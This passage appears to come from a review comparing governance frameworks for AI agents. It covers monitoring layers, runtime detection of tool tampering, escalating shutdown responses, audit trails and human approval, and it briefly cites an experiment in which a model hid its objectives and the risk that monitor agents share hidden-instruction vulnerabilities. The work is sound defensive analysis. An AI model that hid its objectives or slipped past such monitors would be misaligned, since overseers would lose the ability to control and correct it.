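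The healthcare paper by Prakash and colleagues has a table of 14 laws, standards, tools and research findings with the limitations of each. Their own framework is not in the table, but the gaps match what they go on to propose. They note that a directory for finding agents does not enforce policies, and that an experiment in which a model hid its objectives does not provide a lifecycle architecture. Both statements are true, but neither describes a fault in the directory or the experiment, and counting them as gaps makes the field look more deficient than it is.

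Zhou also compares the prototype, which detected seven attacks, with OAuth and OpenTelemetry, which detected none. OAuth grants access and OpenTelemetry records events, so neither could be expected to detect an altered tool. A second table covers two research systems, which Zhou scored from their published designs without running them. Zhou acknowledges that one of them, BAID, gives stronger proof that a particular model did the work, and suggests combining the systems.

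A more informative comparison comes from robotics, where Qin and colleagues tested their framework against five alternatives in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. All the methods that checked actions before execution filtered them equally well. The new framework did better only in runtime detection, with a rate of 61.3% against zero for the others. The others scored zero mainly because they lack continuous monitoring. Still, the result suggests that adding a second kind of check may matter more than choosing between two versions of the first.

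### The case that the field is converging

A scientific meeting that Singapore hosted in May 2026 reached a more optimistic conclusion. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers, government institutes and universities, contributed to its consensus report. The section on agents sets out ten principles, from least privilege to human oversight, and collects government guidance and developers' practices for each. The contributors found that governments are identifying similar principles and that the leading developers have independently built similar controls, though some areas are much more mature than others.

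| Area | Where guidance and practice agree | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limit access to the task, and isolate the agent's files and network | Who enforces the limits when an agent runs outside its developer's control |
| Identity | Give agents their own identities and explicit delegated authority | How to identify agents that exist only briefly |
| Audit | Record actions automatically and protect the record | How to keep one coherent record across several organisations |
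| Testing | Match the release criteria to the agent's autonomy and setting | How to test agents from competing companies together |
| Groups of agents | Treat failures that spread between agents as a separate risk | Most of the methods for detecting and containing them |
| Human oversight | Require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | How to keep reviewers attentive |

The contributors agree most about the design stage, where developers can use established security engineering. They leave agent retirement to future work, although an agent that nobody has properly shut down may still hold valid credentials. They also say governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust agents' autonomy.

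The evidence for convergence comes mainly from documents. The report's contributors saw signs of convergence where several sources had independently recommended or implemented the same principle, and they describe their findings as exploratory. Some of them work for companies whose practices the report cites. Their survey shows that informed people agree on what to do, but it does not measure how much harm the agreed controls prevent.

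The approaches can also use the same term for different things. Runtime assurance in aviation depends on a trusted fallback, but the Singapore contributors use the term for checking that an agent still behaves as it did when it was approved, with measures such as monitoring for drift and isolating sessions. A company could follow their advice well and still have no fallback.

Governance frameworks can be both converging and fragmented, because they mostly agree on principles and mostly differ in implementation. Two companies can both accept that agents need tamper-evident logs, yet one stores full text and the other stores hashes. If their agents cause a loss together, an investigator may be unable to combine the records. People proposing a new framework also benefit from describing the field as fragmented, while the organisers of a consensus meeting benefit from finding agreement.

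### Attempts to join the approaches

AGENTSAFE, a framework from IBM, combines threat assessment, runtime controls and audit. It links each of the agent's actions, from planning to tool use, to a protected chain of evidence. Separate agents watch the main one for changes in behaviour, and the system responds to problems in increasingly strict steps. It might first slow the agent's use of tools, then cut off sensitive resources, and finally shut the agent down. Slowing the accounts-payable agent would be a poor first response, because one payment is enough to lose $4,800. The watching agents could also share the main agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions if they use the same model.

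Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System is a single architecture meant to connect a person's original request to its final effect. This addresses the gaps between separate products, but a company would have to fit its existing products into the architecture or replace them, and would depend more on one design being right. Neither this architecture nor AGENTSAFE appears to have a published trial that measures how much harm the whole design prevents.

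Qin and colleagues tested a combined design, but only in simulation. Their governance layer sits outside the agent and checks which software modules it may use, applies policies, watches execution, manages recovery and lets a person take over. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the share of unsafe runs that continued fell from 100% to 22.2%, which would still be a serious problem for a robot working near people. The healthcare framework also combines several approaches and was also tested only in simulation. It reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance, even under the least favourable assumptions tested, but the benefit depended on sustained adoption.

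Crosswalks are less ambitious and much cheaper, and can spare a company from answering the same question twice. However, requirements on the same subject may differ. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt them, for example with a stop button. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should define checkpoints that need a person's approval. A crosswalk could list both under human oversight, and a company with a good approval step could wrongly conclude that it also had a way to stop the agent. A fair way to test a crosswalk would be to give the same records to auditors working under each framework and see whether both accept them.

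NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative works at the level of the whole industry. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's related work, including its identity project and planned control overlays for agents, is still unfinished. Common protocols could eventually let one company check the origin and authority of a request from another company's agent. But the initiative is a programme of work, so there is no single control to test.

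### The case for several frameworks

A single framework might not be an improvement. Khoo and colleagues identify a different main audience for each of the four frameworks they compare. ARC is for governance, product and security teams; dimensional governance is for policymakers; OWASP's guide is for security engineers; and Google's guidance is for security leaders and system builders. A finance director deciding whether to approve an agent does not need a list of 17 technical threats, and a scale of autonomy is little help to an engineer writing a payment rule.

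Separate layers can also catch each other's failures. If a token check passes both halves of the split $7,000 invoice, a runtime rule can still hold the payments. If nobody has written that rule, a reviewer comparing payments with purchase orders might notice the split later, in time to prevent another.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two independent checks each miss 10% of frauds, together they miss 1%. But if an authorisation check and a runtime rule both look up the bank account in the same supplier file, a fraudster who changes that file can get a payment past both. The company should therefore identify the data, software and people each control depends on, and give at least one control an independent source, such as a phone number from the original signed contract.

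The company could apply several frameworks with a single inventory by using the same agent name, version number and task reference in its risk register, access tokens, runtime logs and approvals. An investigator could then trace the $4,800 from the email to the payment, the rule that allowed it, and the person who approved that rule.
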